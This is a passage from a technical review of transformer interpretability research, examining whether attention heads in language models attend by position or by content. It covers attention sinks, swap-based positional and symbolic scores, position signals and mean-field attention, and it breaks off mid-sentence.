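Much of the theorem's result follows from its restriction on the first layer. Since that layer can't read content, its attention can depend only on distance even before training, and gradient descent only has to find the right distance. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why heads in real models come to ignore most of the content they could read.

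The offset comes from the data. The head learns to attend one place back because each answer's input is one place before it. Cheng and colleagues note that if the input came $\Delta$ places before the answer, the same reasoning would give a slash at $\Delta$. This is hard to reconcile with the pattern being intrinsic to the architecture. The theorem instead supports an architectural tendency to form a slash head during training, given RoPE, a shared component and data for which attending at a fixed offset is useful. Its guarantee for unfamiliar prompts is also narrower than the random-token test, because it covers new linear functions but only familiar inputs.

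### Sinks survive random tokens but not repetition

Gu and colleagues tried a wider range of inputs on attention sinks. They first took 100 texts from each of 17 kinds of source, including legal opinions, computer code, emails and mathematics problems. The share of heads with a sink hardly differed between sources in any of four models. They then compared ordinary text with random tokens and with a single random token repeated throughout:

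| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Sinks appear in these models with 17 kinds of text and with random tokens, but not with a repeated token.

In the three models that use RoPE, all copies of the token enter the first layer with the same vector, so they have the same value. A weighted average of identical values is that value, whatever the weights are. All positions therefore leave the first layer with identical vectors, and the same argument applies to every later layer. Nothing distinguishes the first token any more, and the very large activations that normally mark it appear at every position.

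The same equality holds with NoPE, ALiBi and T5's relative bias. In a NoPE model, each of $t$ identical tokens gets a weight of exactly $1/t$. With ALiBi, the first token gets the least weight because it is the furthest away. For RoPE, Gu and colleagues prove an upper bound. If no logit is larger than $\xi$ in size, no token's weight can exceed

$$\frac{e^{2\xi}}{e^{2\xi}+t-1}.$$

With $\xi=2$, this bound is 0.05 for 1,000 tokens but 0.46 for 64 tokens, which is above the sink threshold of 0.3. So the proof rules out sinks only in long enough texts. For short texts, the evidence against sinks is the measured sink rate of 0%.

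GPT2-XL keeps its sinks because it adds a different learned vector at each position, so the copies are not identical. When Gu and colleagues swapped the vectors for positions 1 and 5, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 62.3% to 1.4%, while 57.6% had one on the fifth token.

The repeated-token test shows that the causal mask and softmax don't force a sink for every input, even in a model that normally has one in nearly every head. The result also fits Li, Jiang and colleagues' finding that Llama-2-7B detects its sink by the lack of averaging in its attention output, since averaging identical values changes nothing.

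### Random words as a stand-in for distant text

Random text can also help predict how a head will behave on real text. In *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention*, Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues (2025) studied when a head could ignore most of a long prompt. They defined a 128-token window containing the first 16 tokens and the most recent 112. In their main analysis, a head counts as local for a given query if at least 60% of its attention falls inside this window.

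Many heads switched between local and long-range attention from one query to the next, which an average attention pattern would hide. In Llama 3-8B, treating about 70% of heads as permanently local left results on the RULER long-context benchmark largely intact. Choosing which heads to treat as local separately for each query raised that share to about 90%.

Making that choice exactly requires all the logits, which defeats the purpose of ignoring distant tokens. Donhauser and colleagues instead treat the distant keys as draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_K$ and covariance $\Sigma_K$. For a query $q$, the logits then have mean $\mu_s = q\cdot\mu_K/\sqrt{d_k}$ and variance $\sigma_s^2 = q^\top\Sigma_K q/d_k$. The estimated total of $e^{a}$ over $T$ distant tokens, where $a$ is a token's logit, is

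$$T\,e^{\mu_s+\sigma_s^2/2}.$$

For 7,872 distant tokens whose logits have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the exponentiated logits sum to about 13,000. The head is local if the same sum for the window is at least 1.5 times as large, and a single token in the window with a logit of 9.9 is enough for that.

The mean and covariance can come from text other than the prompt. Donhauser and colleagues computed them from words drawn at random from Wikipedia, which gave the most reliable results across tasks. In a task with a very repetitive prompt, the random words worked better than the prompt's own keys, and a single repeated word worked worst. In another task, the prompt's own keys worked best.

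The broad distribution of a head's keys is therefore similar enough on random words and real text to be useful. The head's attention pattern still depends on the real text, which supplies the query and the nearby keys. It also depends on the question. When the prompt contained a long document but asked for a short description of language models, which didn't require the document, far more heads became local.

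### What random text leaves in place

A random prompt still has a length and an order, and the causal mask and positional encoding work as usual. Donhauser and colleagues' estimates became much worse when the list of random words was longer than the real prompt, so the keys evidently carried information about position.

Random tokens also have identities that a head can match. But among 6,000 tokens drawn uniformly from Qwen's vocabulary of about 152,000, only around 120 pairs are the same, so an induction head has few repeated tokens to match. If its pattern disappeared, that would not show that the head needs meaningful text. Induction heads need repetition, and researchers routinely detect them by repeating a sequence of random tokens, as *Tracing distinguishability through transformer processing with stochastic LayerNorm* (2026) does with a GPT-2 model.

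A pattern that survives the switch to random tokens may also be a head's fallback. A head that attends to a matching token when there is one, and to the previous token otherwise, would look like an almost perfect previous-token head on random text. The Llama head whose score rose from 0.333 to 0.749 could work this way, or it could have a positional preference with a little content-matching added. The random-token test alone can't distinguish the two.

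A pattern that weakens on random tokens is just as hard to interpret. Sampling tokens uniformly makes obscure word fragments as common as "the", so the input is unlike almost anything in the model's training data. Mistral-7B's sink rate fell from 97.5% to 75.2% under this test. Some of its sinks may depend on ordinary text, or the unfamiliar tokens may disrupt the earlier layers that normally give the first token its unusual vector.

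## Moving tokens and position signals separately

Swapping the positions of tokens in a text can distinguish a preference for certain positions from a fallback that appears when no token matches. After the swap, attention moves with the tokens if it depends on content and stays at the same positions if it depends on position. The reverse experiment keeps the tokens in place and changes the model's position signals.

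### Attention that stays and attention that follows

Urrutia and colleagues state both possibilities as conditions on the attention logits. Take one query, and let $a(k,j)$ be the logit that the head would produce if the vector of token $k$ stood at position $j$. In the text as written, every token is at its own place, so the logits for the earlier tokens are $a(1,1)$, $a(2,2)$ and so on. The head acts *positionally* on this text if, for all earlier $j$ and $k$,

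$$a(k,j) = a(j,j),$$

and *symbolically* if

$$a(k,j) = a(k,k).$$

These values form a table with one row per token and one column per place. With three earlier tokens, a head that favours the second place and a head that favours the second token might have the tables

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 3 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

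The text as written shows only the diagonal of each table, which is 0, 3, 0 in both. The two heads therefore have the same attention pattern on this text, and only a swap can distinguish them.

The definitions apply to one text and one query at a time, so a head can act positionally on one text and symbolically on another. A NoPE head's logit has no term for position, so the head acts symbolically on every text with any weights, which makes symbolic behaviour an architectural constraint. A RoPE head acts positionally whenever all the earlier keys are identical.

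A head can meet both conditions only if its logits for all earlier tokens are equal. For any two diagonal logits $a(j,j)$ and $a(k,k)$, the logit $a(k,j)$ shares a column with the first and a row with the second. If every column and every row is constant, all three logits must be equal.

Urrutia and colleagues' exclusion theorem extends this to heads that nearly meet both conditions. Draw $j$ and $k$ at random. Let $D_{\text{pos}}$ be the average squared change in the logit at place $j$ when token $k$ takes the place of token $j$, and let $D_{\text{sym}}$ be the average squared change in a token's logit when it moves from its own place to another. Then the variance of the actual logits satisfies

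$$\mathrm{Var} \le D_{\text{pos}} + D_{\text{sym}}.$$

The proof uses the table in the same way. The variance is half the average of $(a(j,j)-a(k,k))^2$. Each difference splits at $a(k,j)$ into a change of token and a change of place, and the inequality $(x+y)^2 \le 2x^2+2y^2$ gives the result. If both averages are 0.01, the logits have a standard deviation of at most 0.14, so a key one standard deviation above the mean gets only about 15% more weight than a key at the mean.

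The theorem's "nearly even attention" excludes the query's own position, so a diagonal head that puts almost all its weight on the current token and spreads the rest evenly meets both conditions. The averages can also hide a rare but important token. Suppose a head gives one token among 1,000 a logit 5 higher than the rest, wherever that token is. It puts about 13% of its weight on that token and less than 0.1% on each of the others. The head is perfectly symbolic, yet $D_{\text{pos}}$ is only 0.05, because most exchanges replace one ordinary token with another.

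### Scoring a swap

Trying every order of a long text is impossible, so Urrutia and colleagues divide the text into blocks and swap two at a time. They record the average attention weight that the final token gives to the tokens in each block. If blocks $i$ and $j$ have averages $d_i$ and $d_j$ before the swap, and the same two places have averages $v' = (d_i', d_j')$ afterwards, the scores for that swap are

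$$s_{\text{pos}} = \cos\big(v', (d_i, d_j)\big), \qquad s_{\text{sym}} = \cos\big(v', (d_j, d_i)\big).$$

The positional score compares the new weights with the old ones at the same places, and the symbolic score compares them with the old ones in reverse order. Some examples:

| Before the swap | After the swap | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.1 | 1 | 0.28 |
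| 0.7, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.7 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 0.7, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The scores are not shares of a head's behaviour. The head in the first row has a symbolic score of 0.28, even though its attention doesn't depend on the tokens at all. The fourth row's head doesn't depend on them either, but it attends only slightly more to one place than to the others, and its symbolic score is 0.92.

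A head's overall score is an average over swaps in which each swap counts in proportion to $e^{|d_i-d_j|/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a constant. Swaps between blocks with very different weights therefore count most. This helps with the rare token among 1,000, because the swaps involving its block dominate the average.

However, a cosine ignores the overall size of the weights. A head might put 99% of its attention on the opening marker and spread the last 1% evenly over the blocks. As long as the marker isn't in one of the swapped blocks, this head scores 1 on both measures, just like a head that spreads all its attention evenly. Two high scores can therefore result from a strong attention sink.

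An untrained head should also produce two high scores. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) tracked both scores through the training of a 12-layer model. Both started high in every layer, when attention was still nearly even, and separated only as the model learned. A gap between the scores is therefore more informative than a high value of either one.

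### Names and colours in Gemma

To apply the scores to a trained language model, Urrutia and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2b-it a list of 256 people and their favourite colours, in lines such as "Alice likes the color Red". The prompt ended with a question about one person. Swapping two whole lines keeps each name with its colour, so the correct answer stays the same. They chose nine evenly spaced lines, asked about each one, and made nine swaps for each question.

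Heads in early layers tended to have high positional scores, and heads in late layers tended to have high symbolic scores. The two scores were negatively correlated across heads, which Urrutia and colleagues regard as strong support for the exclusion theorem. But some of that correlation comes from how the scores are calculated. When two blocks have unequal weights, the closer the new weights are to one order, the further they must be from the reverse order.

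The scores also depended on which line the question was about:

| Line in question | Average positional score | Average symbolic score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 128 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 256 | 0.77 | 0.47 |

The model's weights stayed the same and the questions differed only in the name, so "positional" and "symbolic" can't be permanent labels for these heads.

The choice of swaps may account for part of the change. Nine lines form 36 pairs, so nine swaps per question can't cover them all, and each swap probably involved the line the question was about. A head that always favours the end of the list would then show this preference in nearly every swap when the question is about the last line, but in only one swap when it is about the first. Its average positional score would be higher for the last line even if the head behaved the same way for both questions.

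#### Fast and slow rotations

Urrutia and colleagues also scored each pair of rotating coordinates as if it were a separate head. In Gemma-2-2b-it, which has 128 pairs per head, the slowest pairs were mostly symbolic, moderately fast pairs were mostly positional, and the fastest often scored high on both. They found a similar link between speed and behaviour in two Llama 3.2 models and two Qwen2 models.

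One head in the middle of Gemma shows all three cases. Its slowest pair turns by about 0.0001 radians per token, and the attention computed from that pair alone followed the lines when they moved. A pair that turns by 0.0025 radians per token produced attention that stayed in place. The fastest pair, at one radian per token, produced nearly even attention.

The length of the prompt helps explain this. A list of 256 five-word lines has at least 1,280 tokens. Over that distance, the slowest pair turns by 0.14 radians, so a line's position has little effect on its logit. The middle pair turns by 3.3 radians, slightly more than half a turn, which is enough to separate the start of the list from the end.

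The result for the fastest pairs may only appear to conflict with the findings of Barbero and colleagues and of Cheng and colleagues, who connect previous-token heads with fast rotation. A pair that turns by one radian per token completes most of a full turn within a five-word line, so averaging the attention over the line would hide any preference for a particular token in it. A previous-token head also attends right next to the query, outside the swapped lines. The block scores measure preferences between distant parts of a list, so they are a poor test for a slash one token back.

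The head in the middle of Gemma also shows that a head can have two high scores without attending evenly. Both of its overall scores are fairly high because its logits get most of their size from slow pairs and some from intermediate ones, a pattern similar to the third row of the table of swaps. This link between speed and behaviour is a correlation in Gemma. The causal evidence comes from small models in which Urrutia and colleagues set the rotation speed before training.

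### Swapping the prompt or the vectors inside the model

Urrutia and colleagues' paper is unclear about what they swapped. The main text and formal definitions apply the scores to the vectors entering each layer, which suggests that they exchanged those vectors and kept everything else fixed. But the appendix describes making "alternative inputs" by moving the pairs, which suggests that they reordered the prompt and ran the whole model again.

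In the first layer of a RoPE model, the two procedures are equivalent, because the vectors there depend only on the tokens. In deeper layers they can give opposite results:

| How the head finds its target | After swapping the layer's vectors, attention | After reordering the prompt, attention |
|---|---|---|
| By matching the token's content | Follows the token | Follows the token |
| By matching a position that earlier layers stored in the key | Follows the token | Stays in place |
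| From a query in which earlier layers stored the target's place | Stays in place | Follows the token |

The two-layer NoPE construction of a previous-token head behaves as the second row describes. Swapping the vectors also moves the positions stored in them, so the head counts as symbolic. If the prompt is reordered instead, the first layer recomputes the positions, and the head still attends one position back.

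Gemma may have something like the third row. In one positional coordinate pair of the head described above, the keys point in roughly the same direction, while the queries spread out much as they do in a small model where the query's angle encodes the position to attend to. For a question about Alice, earlier layers would have to find her line and pass its position to the query. If her line moved in the prompt, they would presumably pass on the new position, and attention would shift to it.

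This affects the interpretation of the drift from positional early layers to symbolic late ones. If Urrutia and colleagues exchanged vectors, some of the drift may reflect position information that earlier layers had already written into those vectors. If they reordered the prompt, the scores describe the whole model's behaviour, but a change in one head's attention could come from any earlier layer. Reordering also changes the vectors of tokens that stay put, because the causal mask lets every token between the two swapped lines attend to its predecessors, and those are now different. Running both the vector exchange and the reordering on the same heads would show how much each of these effects matters.

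### Moving the opening marker

Moving a single token can show whether an attention sink follows that token or stays at its original position. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that when the beginning-of-sequence marker moves to position 8 in a Llama and a Mistral model, the sink moves with it and receives nearly the maximum possible attention from a head. In Qwen-2.5-3B, which does not add the marker automatically, the sink forms on the first token by default.

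The marker at position 8 can attend to the tokens before it, so the causal mask no longer guarantees the lack of averaging that Li, Jiang and colleagues found to distinguish the sink in Llama-2-7B. These models have apparently learned to recognise the marker itself.

It is less clear whether a sink requires the marker. Replacing the marker at the start with an uncommon token suppressed the sink there, but in Gu and colleagues' random-token test, most of Mistral-7B's heads kept their sink on the first token.

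### Changing position vectors in GPT-2

GPT-2 small has 1,024 learned position vectors, which are easy to change without changing the text. Replacing each group of ten consecutive vectors with their average gives ten neighbouring tokens the same position vector. The model's predictions hardly change, and its main previous-token heads, in the third, fourth and fifth layers, still attend to the previous token. Performance begins to break down only when the groups reach 50 or 100 vectors.

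The causal mask still provides information about token order, so these heads may not be finding the previous token by its content. Blocking every fifth token from attending to the one before it in the first four layers disrupts the strongest previous-token head, which is in the fifth layer, even though all the position vectors are intact.

The heads in the third and fourth layers attend to the previous token indirectly. Their logits rise with position but drop sharply for a token that matches the current one. The mask rules out tokens after the current one, and the drop rules out the current token, so the previous token has the highest remaining logit. This method requires position information that increases steadily from one token to the next, and the original position vectors aren't its only source.

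Feeding the model a single word repeated 1,024 times helps isolate the position signal. Subtracting a layer's average vector leaves a remainder that varies only with position. Averaging this remainder over groups of ten positions just before the third layer badly damages the previous-token pattern there. The same change before the fifth layer barely affects the strongest head, which combines the results of earlier heads. But that head has trouble when the same token occurs twice in a row, which suggests that it partly depends on content. Most of this evidence is attention plots for individual texts, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how often the mechanism fails.

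Attention to the opening marker can supply position information too. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examines three early heads that attend most to this marker. The amount of attention the marker receives depends on the query's position, while its value vector is the same for every query. If the marker gets a weight of 0.9 at one position and 0.6 at another, the head adds different multiples of that vector, and later layers can use the difference. These heads therefore write position into the token vectors, even though the marker looks like an ordinary sink in the attention pattern.

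### Changing the mask or the position indices

Changing the position indices that set the rotations makes a similar separation possible in RoPE models. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, compared changes to these indices with changes to the causal mask. They gave Mistral-7B a list of 50 random keys and values and asked for the value of one key. In layers 15 to 20, the final token attended more to the correct pair when it was near the start or end of the list than when it was in the middle, and the model's accuracy followed the same pattern.

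They then prevented the correct pair from attending to earlier tokens, except the first token of the prompt, in layers up to the eighth. Accuracy and attention to the pair in layers 15 to 20 both rose, wherever the pair was in the list. When the pair was in the middle, attention to it came close to the level for a pair at the beginning. Since the mask and the position indices in layers 15 to 20 were unchanged, the effect must have reached those layers through the token vectors.

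Changing the position indices did much less to remove the bias. Giving the correct pair the last pair's indices somewhat increased attention to it. When the correct pair was near the end, giving it the first pair's indices reduced attention to it. These changes applied in every layer. When Yu and colleagues changed the indices only in early layers, attention in later layers stayed almost the same.

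They conclude that the mask writes position information into the token vectors and that this information contributes to the bias. But changing the mask also keeps the contents of other pairs out of the correct pair's vectors, which could make that pair easier to find. The change may also partly turn the pair into a sink, since Li, Jiang and colleagues created new sinks in Llama-2-7B with a similar block. The rise in accuracy suggests the pair became more than a sink, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from position information and how much from cleaner content.

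Yu and colleagues avoided the mixing problem with a more targeted experiment. They averaged Mistral's token vectors over 2,000 random strings and looked for coordinates that rose or fell steadily with position. One of these, coordinate 213, barely changed when they lowered the position indices of tokens 400 to 600 by 200, but changed considerably when they prevented those tokens from attending to the first 400. The coordinate therefore depends mainly on the mask. They found similar coordinates in several other models, including a NoPE model.

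Yu and colleagues then subtracted 0.3 from coordinate 213 in layers 15 to 20 for one pair in the list. Attention to that pair rose above attention to the first pair, whether or not the question was about that pair. This is direct evidence that the coordinate affects attention independently of the content's relevance. The subtraction was large, though, so the edited vectors may lie outside the range that the model normally produces.

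In Vicuna-7B, multiplying one such coordinate by more than 1 when computing the final token's attention shifted that attention towards the start of the list, and multiplying it by a negative number shifted it towards the end. In a retrieval test with 140 pairs, scaling one coordinate raised Gemma-1.1-7B's average accuracy from 82% to 98%, left Mistral-7B's at 94%, and lowered Llama-2-13B's from 71% to 54%. A coordinate that tracks position can therefore influence attention without being the main cause of a model's position bias. Llama-2-13B may also need the scaled coordinate for retrieval.

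## Splitting average attention into position and content

Yu and colleagues found coordinate 213 by averaging Mistral's token vectors over many random strings, which cancelled differences in content and left the effect of position. The same method works on attention patterns. A head's average pattern over many texts estimates what the head does regardless of the text, and subtracting that average from its pattern for one text estimates that text's effect.

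### Subtracting the average at each distance

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with the GPT-2 small architecture on artificial languages. Each string came from a grammar whose rules replace one symbol with two or three others. After six rounds of replacement, the string has up to 729 characters, all of them 1, 2 or 3 in the harder languages. The characters that descend from one higher-level symbol form a constituent, like a phrase in a sentence. The string doesn't mark where constituents end, but the researchers know where they end from the rules that generated it.

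The models' attention depended mostly on distance, even with an absolute positional encoding. To see what else affected it, Allen-Zhu and Li computed each head's average weight $\bar A_p$ at every distance $p$ and subtracted it:

$$B_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} - \bar A_{\,i-j}.$$

Suppose a head gives on average 0.30 of its attention to the previous token and 0.02 to the token ten places back. If it gives them 0.25 and 0.12 in one string, subtracting the averages leaves remainders of −0.05 and 0.10. The distant token has the larger remainder, although it receives less attention.

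The remainder was highest for tokens at the end of a constituent and dropped sharply one place to either side. It was also higher for pairs in which both tokens ended constituents, especially neighbouring ones. Since the architecture does not encode the grammar, this part of the pattern must come from training, and it depends on content.

Allen-Zhu and Li connect the result to dynamic programming, the standard way to parse such strings. It joins neighbouring constituents into larger ones. They found that a linear function could read a constituent's type from the vector at its last token, so attention between the last tokens of neighbouring constituents would bring together the information a parser needs to combine. This makes it plausible that the model uses dynamic programming, but average attention can't show that it carries out the steps.

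The subtraction leaves some positional effects behind. In a four-token text, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the previous token 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 at positions 2, 3 and 4. The average is 0.36, so the remainder is 0.14 at position 2 and −0.11 at position 4, even though the head ignores content. The causal mask produces this difference, but it can't explain the sharp peak at constituent ends, because neighbouring tokens have nearly the same position.

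### Positional kernels

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, splits the logits instead, in the first layer of GPT-2 small. That model adds a position vector to each token's embedding and then normalises the sum, which mixes the two. Gibson approximates the resulting key as a content part $E_j$ plus a position part $P_j$. The attention weight is then roughly

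$$\alpha_{ij} \approx \frac{p_{ij}\,c_{ij}}{\sum_{m\le i} p_{im}\,c_{im}},$$

where $c_{ij}=e^{q_i\cdot E_j/\sqrt{d_k}}$ is the content factor and $p_{ij}$ is the softmax of $q_i\cdot P_j/\sqrt{d_k}$ over all visible positions. The values $p_{ij}$ form the *positional kernel*, which is the pattern the head would have if every position held the same token. For the six heads that Gibson studied most closely, the approximation typically moved about 5% of the attention to different positions.

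Suppose a kernel gives two tokens 0.8 and 0.2, and their content factors are 1 and 8. The products are 0.8 and 1.6, which add up to 2.4, so the attention weights are 1/3 and 2/3.

The two influences add in the logits. Position favours the first token by $\ln 4 = 1.39$, and content favours the second by $\ln 8 = 2.08$. The difference of 0.69 gives the second token twice the weight of the first.

The effects of position and content do not add up in the attention weights. The second token would have a weight of 0.5 with neither influence, 0.2 with position alone and 0.89 with content alone. Adding content raises the weight from 0.2 to 0.67 if position is already included, a gain of 0.47, but from 0.5 to 0.89 if it is not, a gain of 0.39. The final weight therefore has no unique split between position and content. The weights also depend on the other tokens in the text. A third token with a product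 of 2.4 would halve the weights of the first two while leaving their ratio unchanged.

This weakens one of Allen-Zhu and Li's findings. A content factor of 8 raises a kernel weight of 0.2 to 0.67, but a weight of 0.01 only to 0.075. If a head favours nearby tokens and multiplies the weight of every constituent end by the same factor, the remainder after subtracting the average at each distance will be largest at the nearest end. Distance could therefore still partly explain their result that attention favours neighbouring ends. Dividing by the average instead would be a better test. The contrast between constituent ends and the tokens beside them doesn't have this problem.

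#### When the denominator hardly changes

Gibson found three kinds of kernel in the first layer. Some were concentrated on nearby tokens, some decayed slowly with distance, and some were roughly uniform. The kernels moved through the text with the current token, but their shapes depended little on it.

Broad kernels make the softmax denominator more predictable. If the tokens are independent draws from one distribution, the denominator's variance is proportional to $\sum_j p_{ij}^2$. For a kernel spread evenly over 100 tokens, the denominator's standard deviation is a tenth of a single content factor's. Gibson could therefore take the denominators from one sample text and treat them as constants, which turned the combined output of six heads into a weighted sum over the tokens. Gibson used that sum and the model's weights to identify neurons that respond to the kind of text, including one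 that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

The constants work less well when the kind of text changes. Some of these heads emphasise common words such as "the". Programming text has an unusual share of these words, and it produced outlying denominators in two heads.

The vision model in *Parabolic Positional Encoding* (2026) has separate positional and content factors by design, so separating them needs no approximation. The paper scores each head by the average difference between the two factors, after dividing by the softmax denominator. Most heads were fairly balanced, and the specialised ones clustered in the first five layers. But adding the same vector to every key multiplies all of a query's content factors by the same number. This changes the score without changing any attention weight, so the balance partly depends on an arbitrary scale.

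### Splitting the vectors behind the logits

In later layers, a token's position and content are no longer separate inputs, but researchers can still estimate their effects by averaging the vectors from which the model computes its logits.

*Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend* (Aitken, Cao and colleagues, 2021) splits each vector into three parts, in networks where an encoder reads one sequence and a decoder writes another while attending to the first. The temporal component is the average vector at a given step, the input component is the average of what remains for a given word, and the third part is whatever is left over. The logit is the dot product of an encoder vector and a decoder vector, so it has nine terms.

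The size of these terms depended on the task. When the network translated letters into numbers one by one, the product of the two temporal components alone explained its attention. When it sorted letters alphabetically, that product was negligible, and the logits came mainly from the encoder's input component and the decoder's leftover part. On a longer version of SCAN, the dataset of commands and actions, the temporal product captured more than 77% of the largest logits. For English-to-French translation, no single term dominated.

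The SCAN command "run twice" shows how position and content interact. Its output is "RUN RUN", so the second "RUN" has to come from the word before "twice". In a network without recurrence, the temporal components alone would put the most attention on the word at the same step as the output, which is "twice". But the content of "twice" lowers its own logit, so attention moves to the word with the next-highest logit, "run", one step back.

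These networks are much simpler than transformers, and the one without recurrence has no attention within the encoder or decoder. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, applied a similar split to full transformers. For text $c$ and position $t$, they write the token vector in a given layer as

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}.$$

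Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average departure from it at position $t$, $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average departure in text $c$, and $\mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$ is the rest. The positional part is $\mathrm{pos}_t$, and the non-positional part is the sum of $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ and $\mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$. Leaving out $\mu$, the logit between two tokens has four terms, one for each pairing of these parts. The product of the positional parts produced most of the pattern in GPT-2 heads that attended to neighbouring tokens, while the product of the non-positional parts produced most of it in heads that attended to identical tokens or continued repetitions.

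This split works best when the position and content vectors are nearly at right angles. In GPT-2, the average cosine between the position and text components was about 0.05, compared with about 0.1 for a random baseline. In Llama 2, it was between 0.19 and 0.32, depending on the texts. Overlap makes it unclear which component to attribute the attention to. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) points out that when the subspaces for two features overlap, the split of the logits depends on which feature the researcher removes first.

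The positional part was also much smaller in Llama 2. On one collection of web text, its size relative to the token vectors was 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.14 in Llama 2. Llama's heads may still use position, because RoPE rotates the queries and keys after they are computed from the token vectors, so an average of those vectors misses its direct effect on the logits.

Position can also depend on content. Being in the second sentence, for example, is a kind of position, but the second sentence starts at different tokens in different texts. Averaging by token position leaves this information in the residual. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) found this dependence even in a model they built with separate vectors for absolute position and meaning. Each head summed a logit from the position vectors,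 a logit from the meaning vectors and a learned bias for relative distance. The heads specialised almost entirely in either structure or meaning, but the position vectors came to group tokens by sentence because the feed-forward networks let content update them.

### Averaging by token type

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, by Adler, Byers and Crovella, groups tokens by type rather than position. A type is an entry in the model's vocabulary, such as "October", and each appearance of it in a text is an occurrence.

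For each head, let $W_{st}$ be the average attention that a query of type $s$ gives to type $t$ in texts where $t$ is present. To predict the head's attention in a particular text, Adler and colleagues take the averages for the types in that text and rescale them to add up to one. If each type occurs only once, the prediction is

$$\hat A_{st} = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t'} W_{st'}} .$$

If the averages for three types are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the predicted weights are 0.50, 0.17 and 0.33. Multiplying each weight by the type's average value vector $\mu_t$ and adding the results gives the *mean-field* prediction $\hat z$ of the head's output. Reordering the earlier tokens does not change this prediction.

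A related average, which counts attention to a type as zero in texts where the type is absent, predicts how each type's average vector changes from layer to layer. Adler and colleagues started from the input embeddings and applied these attention averages and the model's feed-forward networks one layer at a time, without running the model on any text. After centring, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual average vectors was 0.91 in GPT-2, 0.83 in Gemma-2 2B and 0.82 in Qwen-3-14B. In GPT-2, processing each type on its own, with only an opening marker before it, gave 0.80, so attention to other tokens improved the prediction but wasn't responsible for most of its accuracy. Predicting a type's average vector well also gives little information about attention in any single text.

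#### Replacing attention during training

Adler and colleagues then put the mean-field prediction into Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, at 19 training checkpoints each. They replaced the output of every head in every layer when the query was one of the 1,000 most common types, which cover 65% of positions. All other queries kept their normal attention.

Up to about step 100, the replacement changed the loss by no more than a few thousandths of a nat. By then, the models had already learned enough to lower their losses by more than three nats.

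But their attention had hardly changed. At the start of training, a head's attention varied by a factor of only about 1.5 across types, compared with more than 20 at the end. The averages $W_{st}$ stayed almost the same until step 128, so the early learning took place in the embeddings, values and feed-forward networks. The replacement evidently worked because attention was still nearly even, as it is in an untrained transformer, so its success doesn't show that training had produced a fixed pattern.

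The gap in loss began to grow around step 128 and kept rising sharply through steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form in Pythia. The timing was the same in all three models, despite a 75-fold difference in size. By the end of training, the larger models predicted text better than the smaller ones, but their losses were similar with mean-field attention. The larger models' advantage therefore depended on computation that is lost when attention is averaged.

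Adler and colleagues attribute the growing gap to context-dependent computation, especially in-context learning, in which a model learns a pattern or task from its prompt. However, their prediction also ignores word order, and the previous-token heads that Li followed in two Pythia models developed in the same period. Such a head attends to the preceding token in almost every text, but replacing its output with an average that ignores order removes this pattern. The gap in loss therefore combines the effects of removing fixed positional patterns and content-dependent ones. Averaging by both token type and distance could help separate these effects.

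#### Deviation from the average

The study measures how far a head departs from its mean-field prediction as

$$D = 1-\cos(z,\hat z),$$

where $z$ is the head's actual output. The deviation is 0 if the two outputs point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Adler and colleagues averaged it over all heads for four kinds of prompt. Some repeated part of a random sequence, so that an induction head could continue it. Others gave five examples of a task, such as finding opposites, and then a new word. The other two kinds were ordinary web text and random tokens with no repetition to use.

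| Prompt | Deviation (GPT-2 / Gemma-2-2B) | Added loss with mean-field attention | Added loss with shuffled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequence | 0.46 / 0.54 | 9.19 / 14.01 | 7.09 / 5.03 |
| Task with examples | 0.37 / 0.50 | 9.90 / 18.02 | 5.86 / 6.33 |
| Ordinary text | 0.29 / 0.47 | 2.36 / 2.36 | 2.53 / 2.72 |
| Random tokens | 0.29 / 0.41 | −0.82 / 2.00 | 0.20 / 0.21 |

Prompts that required more use of context had larger deviations, which supports the measure. But GPT-2's deviation was the same for random tokens as for ordinary text, although the random tokens provided no useful context. Adler and colleagues attribute this to the random tokens being unlike the text from which they computed the averages. They describe the replacement as harmless on random prompts, yet it raised Gemma's loss on those prompts by 2.00, almost as much as on ordinary text. A high deviation can therefore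 result from unfamiliar input as well as context-specific computation.

It also doesn't necessarily mean that the attention pattern is unusual. The difference between the actual and predicted outputs has two parts:

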